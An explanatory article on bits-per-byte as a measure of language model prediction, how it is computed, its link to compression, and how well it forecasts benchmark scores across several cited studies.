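# Bits-per-byte as a predictor of language model benchmark performance, and its limits

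## What bits-per-byte is and what it is asked to predict

Bits-per-byte (BPB) measures how well a language model predicts text. It is the average number of bits the model needs to specify each byte of a passage given everything before it, so a lower figure means better prediction. Developers and researchers use BPB and its close relatives, cross-entropy loss and perplexity, to forecast how models will score on benchmarks. Benchmarks are standard sets of questions, mathematics problems and programming tasks used to compare models, and a model's score on them is usually called its downstream performance.

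The appeal of BPB is mostly practical. Computing it only requires running a model over a text, with no answers to grade, and it can show improvement in models too small for the benchmarks themselves. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a typical case. The main benchmark suite was too hard to show improvement in models with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the developers compared candidate training data by BPB on the correct answers instead. Slagle (2024), in *SpaceByte*, relied on the measure more heavily, judging rival model designs by their BPB for a given amount of computation on the ground that it strongly predicts downstream performance.

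In November 2026, the same kind of number became part of the debate over how fast AI should advance. OpenAI published the log-perplexity (another name for cross-entropy loss) of 13 of its base models on text from its own codebase. Base models have been pretrained on text but have not yet had instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the figure had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool, good for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Using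 loss to track progress assumes that models that predict text better also perform tasks better. How far that holds depends on the exact measure used and the result being forecast.

### From probabilities to bits-per-byte

A language model reads text as tokens, which a tokenizer produces by splitting the text into whole words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities for the next token that add up to one. After "The capital of France is", a good model might assign a probability of 0.9 to "Paris" and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens.

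An evaluator can measure how well a model predicts an existing text without having the model generate anything. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains that a single pass over the text yields the model's probabilities at every position. The evaluator then looks up, at each position, the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

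The cost at each position is the negative logarithm of that probability. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit: a token to which the model gave probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, one at 1/1024 costs 10 bits, and one the model was certain of costs nothing. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Because logarithms turn products into sums, adding up the costs gives the negative log-probability of the whole text. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ that total, in nats, is

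$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

The common measures all come from this one total. If the text has $C$ characters and $B$ bytes, then

$$\text{cross-entropy loss} = \frac{L}{N}, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L/N},$$

$$\text{BPC} = \frac{L}{C \ln 2}, \qquad \text{BPB} = \frac{L}{B \ln 2} = \frac{\text{cross-entropy loss}}{\ln 2 \times \text{bytes per token}}.$$

Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy loss. Perplexity expresses the same information on a different scale: a model with perplexity 9 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among nine tokens. BPC is bits-per-character. BPB is measured over the bytes of UTF-8, the standard text encoding, which uses one byte for an English letter and three for a Chinese character. BPC and BPB are therefore nearly equal on English prose, while on Chinese the BPC is roughly three times the BPB.

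Training software reports loss per token, but BPB measures loss per byte because models split text into tokens differently. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) analyses an OpenAI contest to build the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes, judged only by BPB. On the contest's text, a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens covered about 2.4 bytes per token, and one with 8,192 covered about 3.7. The larger vocabulary produces fewer, longer tokens, but each carries more information and is harder to predict. A model that uses it can therefore have a higher loss per token while predicting the text as a whole just as well or better.

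The way out is to go back to the total. *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) puts the principle simply: the amount of information in a test text does not depend on how one segments it, so bits per word times the number of words must equal bits per byte times the number of bytes. Take two models measured on the same English text:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss (nats per token) | 2.2 | 2.4 |
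| Bytes per token | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Perplexity | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| Bits per token | 3.17 | 3.46 |
| BPB | 0.756 | 0.721 |

A has the lower perplexity, but B has the lower BPB. B predicts this text better, since it needs about 721,000 bits for a million bytes and A needs about 756,000. B's perplexity is higher only because each token it predicts covers more text. Dividing by bytes removes this distortion, but the tokenizer still affects the result in other ways.

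### Why the figure is also a file size

The bits in bits-per-byte are the same bits that measure the size of a file on disk. A predictive model can be used with arithmetic coding to compress text losslessly, meaning that the original can be recovered exactly. The length of the compressed text is the model's total negative log-probability in bits. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates arithmetic coding with the four-letter string AIXI and an alphabet of just A, I and X.

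The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next letters in proportion to their probabilities. In the paper's example, the model gives A a probability of 0.45 as the first letter, so A gets the interval from 0 to 0.45. Since the text begins with A, the encoder keeps that interval, discards the rest and divides again. After an A, the letter I has probability 0.6 and gets the interval from 0.09 to 0.36. Two more rounds leave a target interval from 0.322 to 0.341. The encoder now only has to specify some part of the target. To do so, it goes back to the interval from 0 to 1 and repeatedly halves it, writing 0 when it keeps the lower half and 1 when it keeps the upper. After seven halvings, written 0101010, the remaining interval lies wholly inside the target. Those seven bits are the compressed version of four letters that originally took 32 bits.

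The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities along the way, here about 0.019. Each binary digit of the code halves the interval, so reaching a width $w$ takes about $-\log_2 w$ digits, or 5.7 for 0.019. The code needs a whole number of digits and has to fit inside the final interval, which adds a bit or two however long the text is, a negligible amount for a long document. The decoder runs the same model and makes the same divisions to recover the letters from the digits. A text to which the model assigns high probability has a wide final interval and therefore a short code.

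BPB is therefore the number of compressed bits per original byte, with 8 meaning no compression. In one of their tests, Delétang and colleagues compressed the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia dump. The common compression program gzip reduced the file to 32.3% of its size, or 2.58 bits per byte. Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, reduced it to 8.3%, or 0.66 bits per byte, even though it processed the file in separate chunks of 2,048 bytes while gzip processed it as one stream. The 8.3% leaves out the model, which the decoder also needs. With the parameters counted at two bytes each, the compressed file is 140 times the size of the original. This makes the method impractical for storing Wikipedia, but the equivalence with compression still gives BPB a concrete meaning.

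Prediction and compression are mathematically equivalent. The claim that good compression goes with good answers is empirical, and how people score the answers can affect whether it holds.

### How benchmarks turn answers into scores

Free text is hard to grade because two answers can differ in every word and still mean the same thing, so many benchmarks offer a fixed set of options. There are still at least two ways to score a model on these benchmarks. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) illustrates both with a school science question about which equipment keeps mould spores out of the lungs: safety goggles, a breathing mask, rubber gloves or a lead apron.

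In option-letter scoring, the prompt lists the four options under the letters A to D, and the evaluator compares the probabilities the model gives to the four letters. In answer-text scoring, also known as the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator compares the probabilities the model gives to the full text of each option as a continuation. In both formats, the most probable option counts as the model's answer. The evaluator scores each item 1 or 0, and accuracy is the share of items the model gets right. Answer-text scoring favours short answers, because each extra token multiplies the phrase's probability by a number below one. Evaluators often correct for this by dividing each log-probability by the answer's length in characters or bytes. In a hybrid format, the prompt shows the options, but the model still has to match the full text of one of them.

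The choice of format can change a score by twenty points or more, so a forecast of a benchmark score means little unless it specifies which score. Biderman and colleagues ran several models on the harder part of ARC, a set of mostly four-option science questions, under both formats. Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% with answer text and 81.3% with letters, while Falcon-7B scored 40.2% with answer text and 25.9% with letters, which is about what guessing would give. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, found that answer text gives a clearer signal for small models, while letters become competitive as models grow. Choosing a letter also requires the ability to match an answer to its label. In one of their case studies, two evaluation set-ups ranked the same six Norwegian models in largely opposite order, but the set-ups differed in several other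 respects, so the reversal can't be attributed to format alone.

On other benchmarks, the model writes out its answer. GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems, is scored by exact match. The model writes its working, a script extracts the final answer, and the item counts as correct only if that answer matches the reference. *TokEval* (2026), a suite for comparing tokenizers, gives the model eight worked examples before each of the 1,319 problems. For the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, the evaluator runs the model's program against a set of tests. The score, pass@1, is the share of problems on which a single attempt passes.

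BPB can come closer to these tasks if it is computed only on the correct answer to each item, given the question. This is called answer BPB. *Olmix* (2026), a study of how to mix sources of training data, averaged it over 52 tasks, using the answer text for ordinary questions and a human-written solution for mathematics and code. Answer BPB draws on the same probabilities as answer-text accuracy but ignores those of the wrong answers. It therefore changes smoothly, which makes it attractive for forecasting, but it behaves quite differently from accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.01 and the strongest wrong answer 0.02. If further training raises the right answer to 0.019 and leaves the wrong one unchanged, the number of bits needed to encode the right answer falls from 6.6 to 5.7, but accuracy does not change. A further rise to 0.021 saves only about 0.15 bits,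 yet it changes the item from wrong to right.

### Three forecasts that go by one name

The claim that BPB predicts benchmark performance can mean any of three things, and people often cite evidence for one to support another.

Someone choosing among finished models has to rank candidates that come from different organisations and may differ in size, training data, tokenizer and design all at once. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the BPC of 31 public models on recent web text, code and mathematics papers, and found a correlation of about −0.95 with average benchmark scores in each matching area. The main result covers only base models, because fine-tuning turns a model away from predicting arbitrary text. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) attempted a similar ranking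 of 18 reasoning models on difficult tests such as competition mathematics. Loss on general web text gave an average rank correlation of only 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. The two results are compatible because the models, texts and tests all differ, but they show that the high correlation does not hold for every set of released models.

Another problem arises when a developer planning an expensive training run has settled the recipe (the data, architecture and training procedure) and wants to know what benchmark score it will reach at a larger size. The usual approach, two-step prediction, is to train a series of small models, fit a curve that gives the loss for any model size and amount of data, and then fit another that converts loss into a benchmark score. A forecast that misses the score by ten points is a failure even if the larger model does turn out better than the small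 ones. It helps that the recipe stays fixed. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on earlier evidence that models with equal loss have equal capabilities if their pretraining data are the same. They also warn that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors.

To choose between training recipes, a forecast only has to rank them correctly. A team with 25 candidate collections of training data cannot afford to train a large model on each, so it trains small ones and picks the recipe that does best. Suppose two recipes would score 50% and 51% at full size. A forecast of 45% and 46% is five points off on both but leads to the right choice, while a forecast of 51% and 50% is only one point off on both but leads to the wrong one. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) therefore report decision accuracy, the share of recipe pairs in which the forecast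 picks the true winner, separately from prediction error. They trained models on 25 data recipes at 14 sizes. Ranking the recipes by the benchmark scores of models with 150 million parameters picked the right winner at one billion parameters in about 80% of pairs. Eight methods of extrapolating from several sizes did no better for the same computing budget.

This kind of choice often varies the pretraining data, but equal loss means equal capability only if that data stays fixed. That is a good reason to use answer BPB here instead of BPB on general text, as *Olmo 3* and *Olmix* did.

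BPB is an average over many bytes, some much harder to predict than others. In the byte-level models trained in *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), many bytes had almost no loss, and the large losses clustered at a few positions. Two models with the same average could therefore differ on exactly the bytes that a task depends on. For this reason, some researchers supplement BPB with a structural measure, which describes the pattern of a model's predictions or internal representations. One example is the Hurst exponent, which expresses how strongly a series depends on its distant past.

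## Measuring bits-per-byte: the calculation and the choice of text

Two evaluators can run the same model on the same file and report BPB figures several per cent apart, and the gap between competing models is often no larger. The evaluators may have split the text into different pieces, included markers that are not part of it, or averaged the documents differently.

### Choosing text the model has not seen

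A model may have memorised a passage it saw during training, and a low BPB on that passage is then weak evidence of how well it predicts other text. The usual sign is that the model does much better on the suspect text than on similar text written after its training data ended. Large models memorise more than small ones, so the error also tends to exaggerate the benefit of size. Taylor and McCoy, who compared models from five families on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, warn that public test data can be gamed over time. Fresh text is safer, and Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, took their code samples from recently released repositories and checked that the models had not trained on the test data.

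The sample also has to be long enough, because a small share of hard-to-predict bytes accounts for much of the total. Wang and colleagues found that a byte-level model with one billion parameters used less than 0.1 bits each for 57% of bytes, but more than 4 bits each for 7.4%. That 7.4% alone adds at least 0.3 to the model's BPB, so a short sample that happens to contain a few more such bytes gives a noticeably different figure. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) measured Llama-3.2-1B on 4,000 bytes and reported a BPB of 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.69 to 0.83. Such intervals shrink roughly with the square root of the sample's length, so an interval a tenth as wide would take about 400,000 bytes. Comparing two models on the same text is easier, since passages that are hard for one are usually hard for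 the other.

### Running the model over the text

The evaluator splits the text with the model's own tokenizer, so the number of tokens can vary a good deal between models. In Taylor and McCoy's test, the same articles came to 288,768 tokens for Llama 3 and 328,704 for Mixtral. Gemma 3 27B needed about 1% fewer bits than Mixtral 8x7B for the whole text, even though Mixtral had a much better (lower) perplexity, 4.10 compared with 4.74.

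A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window, so long documents must be split into pieces. If the pieces do not overlap, the model predicts the start of each one with almost no context, and BPB comes out too high. Five of the six token counts that Taylor and McCoy list are exact multiples of 512, which suggests that their software cut the text into 512-token windows, far shorter than most of these models can read. When windows are too short, the loss falls from the beginning of each window to its end, and BPB drops when the evaluator repeats the test with longer windows. The evaluator can fix this by overlapping the windows, moving forward half a window at a time and scoring only the second half. Every token then has at least half a window of context, except at the start of the document, but the test takes about twice as much computation.

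The amount of text that fits in a context window of a given number of tokens depends on the tokenizer. At 4.56 bytes per token, a window of 2,048 tokens covers about 9,300 bytes, but in a byte-level model it covers only 2,048 bytes. Wang and colleagues therefore gave their byte-level models windows of 8,192 bytes.

Evaluators also treat document boundaries differently. They may score each document separately, which leaves its opening without context, or join documents into a continuous stream, where each opening follows unrelated text. Chirkova and colleagues joined texts into sequences of 800 tokens to give the models more context. Both methods are defensible, but they produce different figures, especially for short documents such as social media posts. When documents are scored separately, many models can use a beginning-of-text marker as context for the first token. A model without a marker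 gives no probability for that token, and an evaluator who skips it must also leave its bytes out of the count.

The total should exclude the bits for predicting special tokens, which include padding and the markers for the beginning and end of a document. The model may need to read these tokens, but they contain no bytes of the text. If an end marker adds 5 bits to the total, it raises the BPB of a 200-byte message by 0.025 but that of a 10,000-byte article by only 0.0005, so short documents seem harder to predict for no apparent reason.

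### Counting bytes and combining documents

The divisor is the length of the original text in UTF-8 bytes. A common mistake is to use a programming language's standard length function, which in Python counts characters and so gives bits per character (BPC). BPC is close to BPB on English prose, but it is almost twice BPB on Russian, where each letter takes two bytes, and the gap is even larger on Chinese.

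Even with the right count, BPB is a poor way to compare a model's ability in different scripts. Chirkova and colleagues tested the multilingual model BLOOM on Flores-200, a collection of Wikipedia sentences in many languages, and measured 1.21 bits per character on Chinese and 0.80 on French. At three bytes per Chinese character, that is about 0.40 BPB for Chinese, while French stays just under 0.80. The model looks worse at Chinese than at French in bits per character but twice as good in BPB, because a Chinese character carries more information than a French letter and takes more bytes. For translations of the same sentences, the total number of bits is a fairer comparison. For a mixed corpus, a separate figure for each language shows whether a change in BPB comes from the model or from the mix of languages.

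To combine documents, the evaluator divides the total bits by the total bytes. Averaging the documents' separate BPB figures gives a different answer. Suppose a collection contains a note of 1,000 bytes at 1.2 BPB and a book of 99,000 bytes at 0.7. The pooled figure is 0.705, which matches the compressed size of the whole collection. The average of the two figures is 0.95, because it gives the note as much weight as the book. An untrained model provides a quick check on the arithmetic, since its average loss in bits per token should be close to the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size.

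### Other ways to split the same text

One error remains even when every step is right. A tokenizer produces one default split of a text, but the model also gives some probability to other splits. Chirkova and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary of a, ab, b, c, ca and cab, which can spell "cab" in four ways: cab, ca+b, c+ab and c+a+b. The model's probability for the string is the sum over all four,

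$$p(s) = \sum_{t \,\to\, s} p(t),$$

where $t$ runs over the token sequences that spell $s$. Adding them up is called marginalising over tokenizations. The usual calculation keeps only the default split, so it can overstate BPB but never understate it.

The number of splits grows exponentially with the length of the text, and *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that reasoning over all of them is computationally hard, so researchers estimate the sum. In importance sampling, they draw random splits from a distribution $q$ that produces only valid ones, and average $p(t)/q(t)$. Chirkova and colleagues cut the text into blocks, roughly words, and had the model score up to 128 splits of each block. They then sampled one split per block in proportion to those scores, and repeated the process 30 times for each sequence.

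The correction was mostly below 0.5%. For GPT-2 it was 0.45% on Wikipedia, but 1.6% on Twitter posts and 2.0% on transcribed speeches. For BLOOM it ranged from 0.1% on French to 1.3% on Basque. The models gave the most probability to other ways of splitting a word into tokens when the word was long and rare. Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, had already found a larger gap on text unlike the training data.

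Vieira and colleagues got a much bigger effect. They kept a small set of the most probable splits as they moved through the text, and BPB fell by 16 to 19% in all four models they tested. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.66 to 0.53. They say this is partly because the default split is often not the most probable one. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* reports instead that the default split was the most probable one, and that its probability was very close to the sum over all splits.

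Sampling error could explain some of the disagreement. Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025) found in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* that importance sampling often severely underestimates the sum, possibly because it draws too many improbable splits. But they too found that the default split has most of the probability. Vieira and colleagues used only 4,000 bytes of one text, so their result is weak evidence for a general correction of that size. The correction also did not change the ranking of their four models.

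Evaluators can now check the gap with little compute. Pohl and colleagues generate alternative splits without using the model, then have the model score each one in a single pass. Adding the probabilities of any set of distinct splits gives a lower bound on the sum over all splits. Much of the probability outside the default split lies in splits close to it, such as the default with one token broken in two, so even a modest number of samples helps.

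### From general text to the benchmark's own answers

A general web corpus is the easiest choice because it is plentiful, needs no benchmark and gives one figure for many purposes. The held-out set that Wang and colleagues took from the Olmo 3 project has 18,523 documents, including web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts, code and Wikipedia articles. Most of the bytes in such a mixture have little to do with any one benchmark, and an improvement on Reddit posts can hide a decline on code in the overall figure. A corpus matched to the skill, such as the code that Huang and colleagues paired with programming benchmarks, partly avoids these problems. But it requires deciding what counts as a match, which is easier for programming than for common sense.

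Answer BPB, computed on a benchmark's reference answers, comes closest to the task. It also serves as the intermediate loss in model ladders, which are series of small models that developers use to forecast the performance of a larger one. Its drawbacks come from using so little text. Benchmark answers are often public, so contamination is a danger. A mathematics problem may also have many good solutions, and a model that assigns higher probability to a different solution than to the reference gets a poor (high) BPB.

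The boundary between question and answer can also ruin the measurement. Vieira and colleagues gave GPT-2 the opening of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the". The model gave the token for "one" with a space before it a probability of 0.98, a loss of 0.03 bits. When they moved the space to the end of the prompt, the probability of "one" fell to 0.0000005, a loss of about 21 bits. GPT-2's tokenizer normally joins that space to the next word, so a prompt ending in a space is very unusual input for the model. In a benchmark with one-word answers, a stray space in the prompt template could change the loss by more than any difference between models.

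### Signal and noise

The best evidence for answer BPB as a development tool comes from Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*. They asked what makes a benchmark useful for decisions based on small models. A good one should separate better models from worse ones, and its scores should not jump about for no reason. They call the first property signal and measure it on models trained with similar amounts of computation, as the largest difference between any two scores divided by the mean score:

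$$\text{signal} = \frac{\max_{j,k} |m_j - m_k|}{\bar m}.$$

Noise is the variation in one model's score near the end of training. It is the standard deviation of the scores at the last $n$ checkpoints (saved copies of the model), again divided by their mean:

$$\text{noise} = \frac{\operatorname{sd}(m_1, \dots, m_n)}{\bar m}.$$

The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal divided by the noise. Measuring noise between checkpoints of a single run requires no extra training. To check that this was a fair substitute for repeating the run, the researchers trained 20 models with one billion parameters, ten with different random starting points and ten with the data in different orders. Benchmarks that were noisy between checkpoints were also noisy between runs.

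The study covers 30 benchmarks and 465 models, according to its main text (375 models, according to its abstract). Of these, 225 are small models trained on the 25 data recipes of *DataDecide*, and 73 are base models from outside developers. Another 120 are late checkpoints from four training runs, so the number of independent models is well below 465.

As in *DataDecide*, decision accuracy is the share of recipe pairs ranked correctly, so random guessing would score 50%. The ratio of signal to noise predicted which benchmarks had high decision accuracy, with a correlation of 0.79, but neither signal nor noise did so alone. Noise in the large model's score was also associated with larger forecasting errors, with a correlation of 0.65.

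Heineman and colleagues then tried three ways to improve the ratio. The first was to drop noisy parts of a benchmark. Using only 16 subjects from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, gave a decision accuracy 2.6 points higher than using the full set. The second was to average scores over several checkpoints, which raised decision accuracy by 2.4 points on the 30-benchmark average. The third, replacing the usual score with answer BPB, made the biggest change. The table compares the usual score with answer BPB on a selection of benchmarks. Decision accuracy measures how well models with 150 million parameters predict the ranking at one billion, and forecast error is the relative error in extrapolating to a model with 13 billion.

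| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score → answer BPB | Decision accuracy (%) | Forecast error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.2 → 7.0 | 46.0 → 76.7 | 38.6 → 5.9 |
| MBPP | 2.0 → 41.8 | 68.3 → 95.3 | 23.6 → 1.0 |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 → 88.6 | 51.0 → 90.0 | 11.9 → 1.9 |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 → 14.9 | 74.3 → 95.3 | 1.4 → 1.0 |
| ARC Easy | 21.0 → 64.6 | 93.0 → 93.0 | 5.3 → 0.8 |
| Jeopardy | 20.2 → 22.6 | 82.0 → 83.0 | 3.5 → 18.6 |
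| SQuAD | 23.8 → 29.0 | 59.7 → 61.7 | 7.6 → 27.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 → 41.9 | 68.7 → 65.7 | 3.6 → 5.9 |
| PIQA | 4.2 → 8.8 | 73.3 → 72.7 | 0.5 → 1.3 |
| BBH | 3.6 → 2.5 | 64.7 → 55.0 | 67.1 → 12.9 |

The gains are largest in mathematics and programming, where small models get almost nothing right and their scores are mostly due to chance, but answer BPB still measures progress.

Bits-per-byte did not improve every measure on every task. The signal-to-noise ratio fell on DROP (reading comprehension with arithmetic), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and BBH (a collection of hard reasoning tasks). Decision accuracy fell on BBH and on two tests of common sense, CommonsenseQA and PIQA. It did not change on ARC Easy or on AutoBencher, a set of machine-written questions. Forecast error rose on SQuAD, Jeopardy, AutoBencher, CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA, PIQA and BoolQ, all of them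 tests of knowledge, reading or common sense. On several of these, the usual score was already easy to forecast. A higher signal-to-noise ratio also did not guarantee higher decision accuracy, which fell on CommonsenseQA even though the ratio rose almost eightfold.

Decision accuracy uses the same metric for the small models and the large ones. The 95.3% on MBPP therefore means that answer BPB in small models predicted which recipe would have the lower answer BPB at one billion parameters. It does not show whether answer BPB predicted which recipe would write more working programs. Similarly, the answer-BPB column of forecast errors measures errors in forecasting BPB itself, and a 1% error in BPB may correspond to a much larger error in accuracy. The study shows that answer BPB is steadier and usually easier to extrapolate, which makes it a good quantity to track in small models, but showing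 how well it predicts the usual score would require separate evidence.

The advantage of bits-per-byte may also shrink as models get larger, because counting correct answers works much better once models can solve a fair number of the problems. With this usual score, the signal-to-noise ratio of GSM8K was 3.8 for models trained with about as much computation as OLMo 2 1B, and 8.2 for those trained with about as much as OLMo 2 7B.

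### Learning which tokens matter

Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, tried to forecast accuracy itself across model families. They assume that some tokens are more informative about a given skill than others. For example, the loss on the last step of a deduction should be a better measure of reasoning than the loss on the word "the". Their method learns a weight for every token so that the weighted loss tracks the benchmark score.

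Their text consists of 550 examples drawn mostly from the benchmarks' own validation sets. Since every model family splits it differently, they spread each token's loss evenly over its characters and regroup the characters into the tokens of one common tokenizer. A small language model, InternLM2.5 1.8B, then reads the text. Its own parameters stay fixed, but a new layer on top turns its internal representation at each token into a weight $w_i$. A model's capability score is the weighted loss per character,

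$$C = -\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_i w_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $N_c$ is the number of characters. An S-shaped curve converts this into a predicted accuracy:

$$A = \gamma + \frac{1-\gamma}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-\beta)}}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the accuracy expected from guessing, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the steepness and position of the curve. Training alternates between finding the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that best fit the known scores of a set of models, with the weights fixed, and adjusting the new layer to reduce the remaining error, with the curve fixed. Most tasks reached their best result within 300 rounds, which took one to three hours on a single graphics processor.

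Ge and colleagues fitted the weights mainly on smaller models and tested them on larger ones, such as Llama-3-70B and Qwen2-72B. They compared the method with the plain average loss on the same text and with the loss on the correct answers alone, a close relative of answer BPB. They report mean squared errors. Taking square roots gives the typical error in percentage points of accuracy:

| Benchmark | Learned weights | All tokens equal | Correct answers only |
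|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.8 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| BBH | 4.8 | 24.1 | 28.8 |
| GSM8K | 7.9 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| HellaSwag | 6.7 | 5.6 | 18.2 |
| C-Eval | 6.1 | 16.3 | 18.9 |
| CMMLU | 5.8 | 16.4 | 19.2 |

The learned weights perform best on every benchmark except HellaSwag, where the plain average does slightly better. Loss on the correct answers does worst throughout. Ge and colleagues think this is because that loss is sensitive to biases in each family's training data. This is compatible with the good results in *Signal and Noise*, which concerned forecasts of BPB and came mostly from models built to a common design. Answer BPB can be a good guide within one developer's experiments but a bad one when comparing models from different developers.

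The size of the improvement deserves some caution. The list of models mixes base models with chat versions, and fine-tuning for chat disturbs the relation between loss and ability, which puts the two simpler measures at a disadvantage. The learned weights are also much more flexible in fitting the data. On MMLU, their typical error was about 0.5 points on the models used for fitting and 3.8 on the test models. The main limitation is that the method needs benchmark scores from dozens of existing models to produce any weights, so it is useful for estimating a new model's score on a well-known benchmark but not on one that nobody has run.

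### What to report with a BPB figure

Another evaluator can reproduce or reuse a figure that comes with the following:

- the name, version and date of the text, its size in bytes, and any check that the model did not train on it
- the exact model checkpoint, whether it is a base or fine-tuned model, and its numerical precision
- the window length and overlap, in tokens
- whether documents were separate or joined, and how the first token was scored
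- which special tokens the total includes
- the total bits and total UTF-8 bytes for each language and source, and how the documents were combined
- whether the figure covers only the default tokenization
- for answer BPB, the full prompt and the exact answer string, including the space between them
- a confidence interval, or the variation over the last few checkpoints

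## Comparing released models by their bits-per-byte

The simplest way to forecast how released models will rank on benchmarks is to measure their BPB on the same text, in the same way, and assume that models with lower BPB will score higher. The best-known evidence for this is the 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, which found correlations of about −0.95 between BPB and benchmark scores. Model size accounts for much of that correlation in general knowledge, but very little of it in coding and mathematics.

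### The 2024 comparison

Huang and colleagues tested 19 general-purpose models from nine families, including Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Falcon, with 6 to 72 billion parameters. They also tested nine models specialised in code and three in mathematics, each only in its own area. They measured bits-per-byte on a separate set of recent text for each area.

| Skill area | Text for measuring BPC | Benchmarks | Correlation of BPC with average score |
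|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages, 131 million characters | NaturalQuestions, TriviaQA, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, MMLU | −0.935 |
| Coding | Python code from GitHub, 98 million characters | HumanEval, MBPP, DS-1000 | −0.937 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics papers, 101 million characters | GSM8K, MATH, SAT-Math, the mathematics part of MMLU | −0.953 |

Longer context improves compression but does not help on benchmarks with short prompts. The researchers therefore limited every model to a window of 1,900 tokens, which was enough for all the benchmarks, and moved the window forward 512 tokens at a time.

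Averaged over the three areas, BPC had a correlation of −0.93 with the benchmark scores, and a straight line predicted the average score with a typical error of 3.1 points. Among individual benchmarks, the correlation was −0.951 for TriviaQA (factual questions), −0.890 for MMLU, and −0.881 for HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage). Huang and colleagues attribute the weaker HellaSwag result to the models' high scores, which averaged over 80% and left little room for differences. MMLU draws on exams and textbooks, which are unlike most web pages, and its correlation strengthened to −0.930 when they measured compression on textbooks instead. They scored MMLU by answer text, so the result may not hold for the more common option-letter scores.

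Bits-per-byte generally predicted benchmark scores better when the text matched the task. Web text predicted mathematics scores much less well than mathematics papers did, and code predicted general knowledge scores poorly. The amount of text mattered less, since the correlation for knowledge stopped improving at about 3 million characters.

In a line fitted to the published figures for knowledge, the average score rises by about 1.4 points for each 0.01 drop in BPC. The fit is good enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but not to rank two similar models. Mistral-7B had a BPC of 0.605 and Llama-2-7B had 0.612, which suggests a gap of one point, but Mistral scored 57.1 and Llama 51.1. Among the larger models, Llama-2-70B compressed the text much better than Mixtral-8x7B (0.527 against 0.559), yet their scores were almost identical.

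The mathematics correlation of −0.95 also excludes the three Qwen models, and it weakens to about −0.89 when they are included. These models assigned unusually high probabilities to even the least predictable tokens in GSM8K and MATH, which suggests that they had been trained on some of those problems. They also scored better than their BPC predicted. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of ability, but an evaluator trying to forecast scores may not know which models were trained on test problems.

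### A curve instead of a line for code

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, tried the same comparison on newer code models and at first found no clear correlation. They suspected that the scores were misleading, because some base models lost marks for badly formatted answers, while others had seen instruction data during pretraining and scored higher than their underlying ability warranted.

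To fix this, they briefly trained every model further on 4,995 coding examples laid out like the benchmark questions, a step they call format annealing. They stopped training each model once no more than 1% of its answers on one benchmark were empty. StarCoder2-3B went from 136 empty answers to one. They then tested the models on writing, repairing and explaining code, and on predicting what a program does, in several programming languages. They measured BPC on 17 million characters of code from GitHub repositories created between May and November 2024.

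After this, BPC had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the combined score $C$. In other words,

$$\ln C = a - k \times \text{BPC}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad C = e^{a}\, e^{-k \times \text{BPC}},$$

where $a$ and $k$ are fitted constants. On a straight line, each fall of 0.01 in BPC adds the same number of points. On this curve it multiplies the score by the same factor, so further improvements in BPC are worth more to a model that is already good.

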